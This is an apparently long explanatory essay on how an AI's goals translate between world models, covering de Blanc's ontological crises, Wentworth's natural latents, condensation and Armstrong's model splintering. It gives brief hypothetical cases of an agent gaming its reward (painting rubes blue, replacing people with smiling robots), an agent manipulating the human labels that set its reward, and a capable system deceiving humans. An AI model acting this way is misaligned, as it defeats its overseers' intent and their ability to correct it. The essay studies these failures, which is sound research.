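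Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, objected that the training would also instill goals that merely accompany diamonds, such as being close to them or having stones cut in a certain style, as well as goals related to understanding the world. When the agent began to reflect, it would have to resolve the conflicts among these goals, and he saw no reason why the diamond goal should prevail. His human example was someone who enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but we cannot infer from that which feeling will survive reflection. Soares added that Turner had changed the problem. The original challenge was to learn how to aim a powerful system reliably at a chosen target, and an agent that happened to make some diamonds would teach us little about that.

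Turner replied that stray goals were one of his main worries too, but that fairly simple changes to the training might deal with them. As for reflection, he argued that an agent that decides mostly by how many diamonds result would not adopt new values that produce fewer.

This reply is strongest when the agent's model of the world stays the same. When the model changes, the agent has to decide which objects in the new model are diamonds before it can predict that a plan will lead to fewer of them, so it can protect its goal only if it has already rebound the goal correctly. A learned concept has one clear advantage over a count of type-6 objects, which is that it responds more strongly to things that more closely resemble typical diamonds and so can give credit to a near-realizer. But some object will always produce the strongest response, and the training described here doesn't teach the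 agent to recognize when even that object is too unlike a diamond to count.

Turner listed a version of this problem among his open questions. An agent might first model itself as a robot and later learn that it is a program running across many servers. If it had come to value being near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" now meant.

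## Translating a goal between two world models

Turner's robot values being near diamonds and then learns that it is a program running on many servers. To keep its goal, it needs a rule for assigning values to the states of its new model based on the values it gave to states of its old one. De Blanc (2011) proposed such a rule in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He says an agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a model in which its goal may no longer be well defined. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal depends only on percepts, but de Blanc found that unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what an agent's builders want it to do to the world.

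### A rule for small models

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A model with n states has an n × n table Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. It also has a table A, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The programmers write a utility function over the states of the old model.

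To carry the utility function across, de Blanc uses a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be uncertain, so a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The utility of a new state j is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) · U_old(i)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc proposes that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, look up the action's effect there, and translate the result back with a second map. De Blanc calls this second map φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. If both maps are good, the result is nearly the same as the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should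 produce the same sensor readings as the originals.

He measures any shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another and is zero only when the two are identical. If D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of the divergences between the matching columns of two tables, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, the best pair of maps minimizes

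Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which would give tables of the wrong size. The version here follows his description in words.)

This is the kind of search Lewis described. The actions and sensor readings are the old terms, and de Blanc holds them fixed as properties of the agent's body. The theory of a state is its whole role in the model, meaning what leads to it, what it leads to and the sensor readings there. Every possible map is a candidate, and the formula scores how well each one fits.

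### The corridor

De Blanc tried the rule on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none helps. Different starts ended at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ, where each column shows how one new square corresponds to the old ones:

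| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old right end had a utility of 1 and the other squares had 0. This map assigns the 1 to the new right end, so the agent walks there. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, though he allows that someone might conceivably pick the square next to it because the corridor is longer than expected.

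The new corridor's middle square has no counterpart in the old corridor of four, so the map divides it about equally between old squares 2 and 3. This doesn't affect an agent that wants to be at the right end, but an agent that wanted to stand on the second square would value new square 2 at 1 and the middle square at about 0.5. Field would say that the middle square partly counts as "the second square", and de Blanc's rule converts that into a value the agent can use.

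The corridor also shows why the old terms have to stay fixed. If the maps could swap "left" and "right" in the actions and the sensor readings, a mirror-image map would fit equally well, and the agent might walk to the wrong end.

We can also calculate how good the fit is. Every move in the corridor has only one possible outcome, so each divergence is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the detour assigns to that outcome. For example, moving right from new square 2 leads to new square 3. On the detour, new square 2 becomes old square 2, the move leads to old square 3, and de Blanc's φ⁻¹ sends that to new square 3 with a probability of only 0.283, so the divergence is 1.8 bits. The divergences for his two maps add up to about 10 bits, whereas two models with the same structure could reach zero.

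### Two rooms that look the same

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. He also wanted φ to match states one to one whenever the two models have exactly the same structure. These requirements conflict if a model is symmetrical.

Suppose a robot's old model contains two rooms, A and B, joined by a door. The robot can stay or go through the door, and its sensor always reads "gray wall". Its programmers gave room A a utility of 1 because they keep a safe there that the robot cannot see. The new model also has two rooms, P and Q, with the same door and the same gray walls.

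Matching A with P and B with Q gives a mismatch of zero, and so does matching A with Q and B with P, so the structure favors neither map. A map that depends on structure alone would have to treat the rooms alike, with P and Q each corresponding half to A and half to B. But that map has a mismatch of at least 8 bits, and it gives both rooms a utility of 0.5, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer one. Hill-climbing would instead settle on one of the two perfect maps, depending on its random starting numbers, and the robot would act as if that map were certain, with an even chance of going to the wrong room.

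In Lewis's terms, this is a tie between perfect candidates, and the algorithm picks one without reporting the tie. A record of which room the robot started in would break the tie, but de Blanc's models do not include a starting state. Running the search many times would at least show that the search has more than one best answer.

### A score without a pass mark

Now suppose the corridor agent discovers that there is no corridor. It is bolted to the floor in front of a screen. The screen shows the left end, the middle or the right end at random, whatever the agent does, so the agent's new model has a single state.

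The formula still has a minimum, where the one new state corresponds to each old end square with probability 0.26 and to each old middle square with probability 0.24. The new state therefore gets a utility of 0.26, so the rule treats being bolted in front of a screen as about a quarter as good as standing at the right end. The total mismatch is about 22 bits, more than twice that for the five-square corridor, but the rule includes no threshold at which the agent should conclude that its goal no longer refers to anything.

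The rule leaves out Lewis's requirement that the best candidate be near enough, which is step 6 of the search. One could add a threshold, but it would be hard to choose because the total mismatch grows with the number of states and actions. A total of 22 bits might be terrible for a model of a corridor but excellent for a model of a city.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He left open how to handle an agent whose sensors change or whose new model uses time steps of a different length. He hoped mainly to interest others in the problem.

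### The pointers problem

De Blanc assumed that programmers had written the old model and knew what its states meant. When the goal belongs to a human, the old model is in that person's head. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explained why this makes translation difficult. People care about trees, cars and other people, whose existence they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such things latent variables, meaning variables in a model that nobody observes directly. But people care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone can want a missing friend to be happy even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

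Wentworth imagines an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks such a world lower only if its pictures include a news report of mass graves, so the system may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would not solve this, because they cannot foresee all the effects of an action. Some actions might not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

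The system also has to choose which model to use. If it uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but its own model may leave out things the person cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. He concludes that we need to know both when a latent variable corresponds to anything in the world and what it corresponds to. De Blanc's rule addresses only the second question.

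### Natural latents

Two people can make the same predictions with completely different latent variables, so one person's concepts aren't guaranteed to be available in another's model. Yet babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the likely referents before they hear the words. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out a condition that guarantees translation is possible.

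They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's model also contains a latent variable Λ, which is natural if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

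The other condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ. If H(Λ | X) is the entropy of Λ given X, meaning the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ after we observe X, then

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Their standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A thermometer in any sizable region gives the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant region, so the temperature also mediates between the two regions.

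The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to what they will observe in X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variables account for all the dependence between them. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Alice's latent. Bob's latent accounts for all the dependence between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share, including the information about Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once he knows X₁. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from either part, which is what redundancy requires.

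If Bob's latent is natural too, the translation works in both directions, and the two concepts contain the same information.

### Coins

Real concepts will rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem includes error terms. Let ε_med be the mediation error of a latent Λ, measured as the divergence between the actual probabilities and those that perfect independence would give. Let ε_red be the redundancy error of another latent Λ′, meaning the most uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after observing either part. Then

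H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with the example of Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. Λ is the exact bias and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

Once we know the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same median, but they might not if the coin is almost fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the exact bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, compared with a full bit of uncertainty before any flips. So an agent who thinks in terms of exact biases has nearly everything needed to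 understand one who only asks which side the coin favors.

This translation works in one direction only. The median does not determine the exact bias, because a coin that favors heads could do so slightly or heavily. The median also isn't a natural latent, because both batches would reflect how strongly the coin favors heads.

For a case that works in both directions, suppose a drawer contains two trick coins. One lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands tails nine times in ten. Someone picks a coin at random and gives Alice and Bob the results of two sets of tosses. Alice's latent is which coin it was. With one toss in each set, a single result leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The theorem then allows up to 0.94 bits of error out of a possible 1, so the bound is almost useless. With ten tosses in each set, one set leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty, and any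 latent that fully explains the dependence between the sets must identify the coin to within about 0.005 bits. Whether a concept is natural can therefore depend on how much evidence each part of the world contains.

### What the theorem leaves out

Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. The heights of two sisters are correlated, but we cannot work out any of the causes they share, such as their parents' genes, from one sister's height alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that can be determined with certainty from either one alone.

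This is the main difference from de Blanc's rule. The robot cannot tell from its sensor readings which of the two gray rooms it is in. The room is therefore not redundant, and the theorem provides no translation, whereas de Blanc's algorithm picks a room at random. The theorem can also distinguish between the corridor agent's goals. Suppose the agent looks twice without moving, and both models agree on how often each view occurs. The view (left end, right end or neither) is then a natural latent over the two looks. It determines whether the agent is at the right end, so the goal of being there is sure to translate. The goal of being on the second square has no such guarantee, because the second and third squares look the same. De Blanc's rule translates both goals without indicating that one translation is less secure.

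The assumption of agreement is a serious restriction, because agents usually adopt a new model when it predicts better than the old one. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem only to the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, which reintroduces some shared vocabulary as old terms.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's latent might consist of millions of numbers, and the function that extracts Alice's concept from them might be very complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

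### Condensation

Most people's models contain many concepts that depend on one another, so comparing whole systems of concepts would be useful. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) does this. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by comparing concepts to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk never fetches more text than necessary.

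Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen at random from that topic's pair, either "cat" and "dog" or "hammer" and "saw". The topic contains one bit of information, and so does each choice within a pair. If every word has its own notebook, a clerk who needs the first two words reads four bits, two for each, although the words contain only three bits between them because they share a topic. If the topic has a separate notebook tagged for all three words, the clerk reads one bit for the topic and one for each of the two words, which is the minimum.

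A condensation is perfect when answering any combination of questions requires reading as little as possible. Eisenstat proved that, for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions contain the same information in any two perfect condensations of the same variables. This holds approximately for nearly perfect condensations. In Kirchner's example, the topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic.

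Perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. Demski also points out that the theory ignores computation. The clerk can follow instructions of any length without using any computation, whereas a real mind or network cannot.

Eisenstat discusses when concepts match one to one in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). Roughly, this happens when any two concepts bear on sufficiently different sets of observations. Otherwise, each concept in one system may depend on a small group of concepts in the other. He gives the example of a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. One person summarizes the path by its height at certain moments, and another chooses different moments. Each height in the first summary can be estimated fairly well from a few heights in the second, but no single height in the second is its counterpart. Lewis's options for a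 term were one referent, a tie or nothing, but here only a small group of things together fills the term's role.

Eisenstat's example of a good one-to-one match uses observations built from rolls of biased dice. He says the theory needs examples that are less artificial.

### Early tests

Few people work on these questions, so experiments are rare. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

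Kirchner tried the condensation score on features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder finds such features by representing a network's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Principal component analysis, an older technique, finds the directions along which the activity varies most. Kirchner compared both with random directions and tagged each feature with the word positions it correlated with.

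On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86 percent of the gap between the baseline score and the score of the true concepts. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did best on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split that concept into separate features for individual words. On random passages of web text, no method did much better than storing each word separately.

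These results suggest that the score can distinguish good sets of features from poor ones. They do not show that two separately trained systems would arrive at the same concepts, which is what matters for translation. Kirchner says this remains untested and suggests training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best concepts.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach to language models. It assumes that the next word is independent of the preceding text given some underlying concepts, and that the preceding text almost completely determines those concepts. These conditions resemble mediation and one half of redundancy, respectively. If the possible next words are also diverse enough, the model's internal representation of a text is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. This result could help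 with finding the translation because it specifies the form the concepts take inside the network, though someone would still have to separate the mixture.

### Whether valued things are natural latents

Diamond probably meets the conditions well. Any chip of a diamond reveals the same arrangement of carbon atoms, and given that arrangement, the small vibrations in one corner provide little information about those in another. It is less clear whether the things people care about most meet the conditions.

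A friend's smile, tone of voice and diary entries each provide some evidence of their happiness, and grouping many such signs should improve redundancy, as it did with the coin tosses. But if the friend hides their unhappiness from everybody, the signs will all be consistent with one another, and we can recover from any group of them only that the friend seems happy. Wentworth wanted to avoid this confusion between a thing and its appearance. To find happiness itself, we would need to observe parts of the world that reveal it even when the friend is pretending, perhaps inside the brain, and the theorem does not specify which parts to choose.

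Goals about ghosts raise a different problem. Alice might believe that her house has a ghost, and that when it is restless, the attic creaks and there is a draft in the hall. She can infer from either sign alone that the ghost is restless, and given that, the signs are independent of each other, so her latent is natural. Bob attributes the same creaks and drafts to the wind, and his predictions agree with hers. By the theorem, Alice's "the ghost is restless" translates as Bob's "it is windy". An AI system that used this translation to keep the ghost calm would try to shelter the house from the wind, for example by planting trees.

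The translation preserves everything Alice could predict about the attic and the hall, but it loses her belief that the ghost is a dead person with feelings, which is presumably why she cared about the ghost. Most of us would say that there is no ghost, and Lewis could agree because the wind fits too few of the platitudes about ghosts. Natural latents show that something in the other model plays the same predictive role, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough to call it by the same name, so they do not fully replace the near-enough condition either.

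Other valued concepts may depend on the kind of mind that has them. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly progress report, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold but adds that they provide little information about how a mind or network represents information. A commenter on the report argues that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" are natural concepts for humans but less so for AI systems, because they depend on how human minds work. The theorem would still apply to any of these concepts that met its conditions and that an AI system had to represent to predict people. But a system could predict people well without organizing its knowledge around such concepts, and extracting them might then be difficult.

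*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for usually relying on gases, dogs, trees and coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or beauty. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested others. One worried that "chair" is not natural, since stools and airplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Another suggested "honesty", using the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home. We would hardly call the person who sets it dishonest, because we do not think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a much more intelligent system might see its dealings with us in the same way. If so, it could have our concept of honesty and still not apply it to us.

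*An ontology of representations* (2026) raises a more general objection. It accepts the theorem but disputes that the important concepts will generally satisfy its conditions. It argues that even with a gas, an observer has to make choices that physics does not dictate. To define entropy, for example, physicists divide the possible states of the gas into cells and count them, and different divisions give different answers. This criticism is fair for entropy but weaker for energy, which does not depend on any division into cells. It is also a reminder that Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide up what they observe.

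The same essay uses Newtonian mass as a counterexample, because it only partly overlaps with the quantities in relativity. The theorem can accommodate part of this. Mass is very nearly a natural latent over the weighings a Newtonian physicist could carry out, because every weighing of an object gives the same answer. A physicist who knows relativity can translate Newtonian mass equally well as rest mass or as relativistic mass. For an electron in a particle accelerator, the two quantities can differ by a factor of thousands, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because Newtonian physics mispredicts what happens there.

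## Armstrong's model splintering

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a formalism for cases like Newtonian mass, where judgements about familiar situations don't settle how to judge new ones. It separates the situations an old model covered from those only the new model covers, and defines when a goal has one obvious extension to the new situations and when it has several.

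### Features, environments and probabilities

In Armstrong's sense a model has three parts, M = {F, E, Q}.

F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values. Temperature, for example, might take any positive number. A feature can have several values at once, or none. White light, for instance, has many frequencies and no height.

E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values to which the model applies. For Newtonian mechanics, these are situations where speeds are low enough and gravity weak enough that relativity and quantum effects make little difference.

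Q is a probability distribution over E, which lets us infer some facts from others. If E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments, Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that our environment is in E₁ given that it is in E₂.

A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers every environment that M covered and does at least as well there. To state this exactly, Armstrong picks out a part of E*, called E*₀, and a map q that sends each environment in E*₀ to an old one. Every old environment must have at least one new environment sent to it, and it may have many. We can then translate the new probabilities back into the old model:

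Q*₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q maps into E₁. The new model is a refinement if Q*₀ is at least as good as Q. Armstrong doesn't define "good" precisely, but describes it as some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

His main example is a gas. The old model has four features (pressure, volume, temperature and amount) and uses the ideal gas law, in which pressure times volume is proportional to amount times temperature. The law is the same for all gases. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the attraction between molecules and the space they take up, both of which differ from gas to gas. Armstrong's refined model keeps the four old features and adds the volume that one mole of the molecules occupies. The map q drops this extra feature, so a vessel of nitrogen and a vessel of carbon dioxide can correspond to the same environment in the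 old model, "a vessel of gas".

For one mole of nitrogen or carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-liter vessel, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation agree to within half a percent. If we squeeze the same mole into one liter, the ideal gas law predicts 24.9 bar for any gas, while the van der Waals equation gives 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The large vessel belongs to E*₀, where the old model was good enough, but only the new model handles the small one.

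Armstrong explained in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that comparing the translated probabilities with the old ones can show what kind of progress scientists have made. If they match exactly, the new model has only added detail. Usually they differ a little, which means the scientists have also found errors in the old model. Armstrong's slides *“Generalised” models* describe most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement in the probabilities.

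Now suppose that an agent has a reward function R on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model that gives the same answer wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀

This equation determines R* on E*₀ and doesn't constrain it anywhere else. If q covered every new environment, there would be exactly one refactoring, so the agent would have nothing to decide.

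### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong illustrates the ambiguity with an example from Yudkowsky. A factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. At first, the agent's model represents only color and texture, and its reward counts the red objects. A refined model adds shape and whether an object glows in the dark.

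Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the reward. But so is counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects, because every rube has all four features and no blegg has any. So is any weighted sum

α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

since a rube scores 1 and a blegg scores 0. Weights can be negative. One of Armstrong's examples is cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red, whose weights add up to 1 even though it penalizes redness. The table gives the scores for ordinary objects and for three odd ones.

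| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube | Dark | Equal weights | Armstrong's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rube with fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rube painted blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Blegg painted red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

Armstrong uses the first of the odd objects, a red, furred, dark cube. In general it scores 1 − β, which can be any number because β can. The painted rube is more worrying because, under Armstrong's mixture, it is worth two ordinary rubes. An agent that maximized this reward would therefore paint rubes blue, and no amount of training on ordinary rubes and bleggs would have revealed the problem.

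As long as the usual correlations hold, the negative weight does no harm. Suppose the agent sees a red object through a camera that shows only color. The agent's model implies that the object is almost certainly also a smooth, dark cube, so the expected score is still 1.

Adding features doesn't always make the refactorings disagree. If the agent learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and finds that some rubes are red and others reddish purple, all the refactorings still agree on every object it expects to meet. Under Armstrong's first definition, a reward has splintered only if its refactorings disagree about an environment whose probability is above zero.

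### Why some refactorings have to be unnatural

That definition is far too sensitive. Suppose the factory contains a trillion bleggs, a billion ordinary rubes and one rube with fur. Counting red objects gives 1,000,000,001 and counting smooth ones gives 1,000,000,000, so a single object has splintered the reward.

The reward would splinter even if the extra object had no fur. Suppose it is an ordinary rube, containing palladium. One refactoring counts every red object, and another counts every red object except that one. Both match the old reward on all the old objects, so the reward splinters. Any change to the world would have this effect, including the passing of a few more seconds.

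Armstrong compares such rewards to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things first examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

To exclude such refactorings, Armstrong considers only natural ones. A natural refactoring is close to R(q(e*)) on the old environments and has a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward. A refinement splinters a reward if the reward has natural refactorings that are not close to each other.

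The gas example shows why closeness to the old reward is a better criterion than equality. Suppose an engineer rewards a controller for raising the pressure, but calculates the pressure from the ideal gas law. In the new model, the controller could keep using that formula or use the true pressure. Only the formula matches the old reward exactly, but the true pressure is also a serious candidate because it differs by less than half a percent in the large vessel. In the small vessel of carbon dioxide, the two differ by 2.5 bar.

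Armstrong admits that he hasn't defined simplicity or closeness, and suggests measuring degrees of naturalness and of splintering instead of drawing a sharp line. Simplicity is the harder of the two to define because it depends on which features the model starts with. He notes that it matters whether a new feature is temperature or the deviation from some standard temperature. If a model's basic color words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would need a more complicated definition than "grue".

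The exceptional refactoring is also sometimes right. A reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, although "sort every rube except that one" looks just like the rewards the restriction was meant to remove. If the robot had a feature for whether an object is on display, the exception would be simple to state and the robot could get this right.

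Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a similar point. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than it has ever been. Someone's wish for a large bank balance could therefore continue as before or reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that concepts constantly splinter in this way. He would ignore such reversals unless the person's behavior points to one, such as talk of cashing out on a particular date. He also acknowledged that we rely on human judgement to tell that the blockchain's length is irrelevant. The formalism therefore assumes a kind of judgement that the agent itself would need.

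### Starting again from the training model

Naturalness has another awkward property. Suppose that every red object in training is a cube and every cube is red, but that color and shape are independent in the wider world. An agent starts with a model of the training objects that records only color, and a reward that counts red objects. When it moves into the wider world, still recording only color, the reward has one natural refactoring, which is to count red objects. Later the agent adds shape to its features. The reward already applies to red eggs and blue cubes by then, so the only natural refactoring is again to count red objects, and neither step has caused any splintering.

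Comparing the first model directly with the last gives a different result. Every red object in training was a cube, so "count red objects" and "count cubes" fit the training cases equally well and are equally simple. A red egg scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The agent chose between these rules when it entered the wider world, without detecting any ambiguity, because a model without shapes could not express "count cubes".

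Natural refactoring is not transitive, so two unambiguous steps in a row can add up to an ambiguous one. Armstrong concludes that an agent whose reward came from training should check for splintering by comparing each new model with the model of the training environment, not with the latest version of its reward.

Lewis wondered whether a term's meaning should follow each revision of a theory or stay tied to the original. Armstrong's example supports staying with the original, at least where the revisions only add features. In practice, this requires the agent to keep its training data in enough detail to check it later for features the agent had not yet thought of. If the agent had kept only a list of colors, it could not find out later that all the red objects were cubes.

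### Using splintering as a signal

Suppose the agent now discovers what the objects contain. All the rubes in training contained palladium, but many rubes outside training contain vanadium. Counting palladium objects fits the training cases just as well as counting red ones, so the reward splinters. From this the agent learns that it has left its training conditions, even though neither it nor its human supervisor had thought about the contents during training.

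The AI could ask a human. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and Armstrong suggests that the best time to request it is when several natural refactorings are available and they conflict. A human label for a single vanadium-filled rube would distinguish "red" from "palladium".

The agent could also act conservatively. Other proposals for cautious agents include a setting for how cautious to be, but Armstrong argues that they offer no good way to choose it. He would make the agent more cautious as its reward splinters more. One cautious rule scores each object by the lowest value that any candidate reward gives it. With the four single-feature rewards, an ordinary rube scores 1 and every odd object in the table scores 0, so the agent would make ordinary rubes. But if we allowed all the weighted sums, the lowest value for each odd object would be minus infinity, and the agent would treat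 making even one furry rube as infinitely bad. So this kind of caution also depends on first excluding the unnatural candidates.

A 2021 follow-up, *Reward splintering for AI design*, proposes a way of measuring how much the disagreement matters. Each candidate reward gets a measure of fit, which is higher if it is close to the labels on the training data and simple to express. The candidates receive weights accordingly. If V(R) is the most reward that any policy could expect to earn under R, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, we can write the measure as

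D = Σᵢ wᵢ · V(Rᵢ) − V(Σᵢ wᵢ · Rᵢ)

The first term is what the agent could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is the best it can do for all of them with one policy. When D passes a threshold, the agent treats its reward as splintered.

For example, suppose the factory could make ten red objects with fur, ten smooth blue ones or eight ordinary rubes in an hour. If "red" and "smooth" have equal weight, the best policy for each earns 10, so the first term is 10. The best single policy makes ordinary rubes, which earn 8 under both rewards, so D is 2. If the factory could make ten ordinary rubes an hour, D would be zero, although the two rewards would still score red objects with fur differently. D thus depends on what the agent can do, and it can grow as the agent becomes more capable even if the candidate rewards stay the same.

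The agent's own actions can also break a correlation. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI police officer rewarded for enforcing the law. In training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons outside the agent's control. A powerful enough agent could influence the law, and would then have to decide whether its reward was for enforcing the law as it stood or whatever law it could bring about. However, a reward need not splinter as an agent learns. If the officer is also rewarded for satisfying the people it deals with, the two goals may conflict in new cases, but the agent might come to see both as instances of what its programmers approve of and recover a single reward.

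Asking people also has a limit. If an agent can predict the answers to two different questions, and knows that they would lead to different rewards, it is close to choosing its own reward and getting humans to approve it. The follow-up suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a sufficiently knowledgeable agent could predict, and so steer, even the labels on those examples. From then on, the agent would have to extend its reward by its own judgement.

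### Preserving background features

Some features never vary in training, so the reward contains no information about them. In Armstrong's example, an AI trained to distinguish happy people from sad ones ends up replacing everybody with cheerful-looking robots. Everyone in the training set was human, so the reward doesn't penalize robots.

He therefore suggests adding a preference for environments that resemble the training ones. If R_τ is the reward from training, and Q(e) is the probability that the old model gives to environment e, one version is

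R_new(e) = (max R_τ − R_τ(e)) · log Q(e)

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and it decreases as e becomes more unusual. So an unusual environment should get a lower score than a familiar one with the same training reward.

The product fails when the training reward is at its maximum, because the first factor is then zero and so is the score, however strange the environment. Suppose the maximum is 1. A room of fairly happy people has a training reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.01, so it scores 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.46. A room of robots has a training reward of 1 and a probability of one in a trillion, so it scores 0 × (−27.6) = 0, which is higher than the people's score. A weighted sum, R_τ(e) + a · log Q(e), works better. With a = 0.1, the people score 0.44 and the robots score −1.76.

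Armstrong presented the formula as one option among many that would need improvement. His main worry was that any such rule would be too strict. If the date is a feature, every environment after the end of training is unusual. He suggested two ways to relax the rule. Designers could include robots in the training set as negative examples, so that the ordinary reward covers them. They could also let some features, such as the date, vary freely and let others diverge from one another. For instance, a medical AI that has seen only healthy people might need permission to treat brain activity as more important than digestion.

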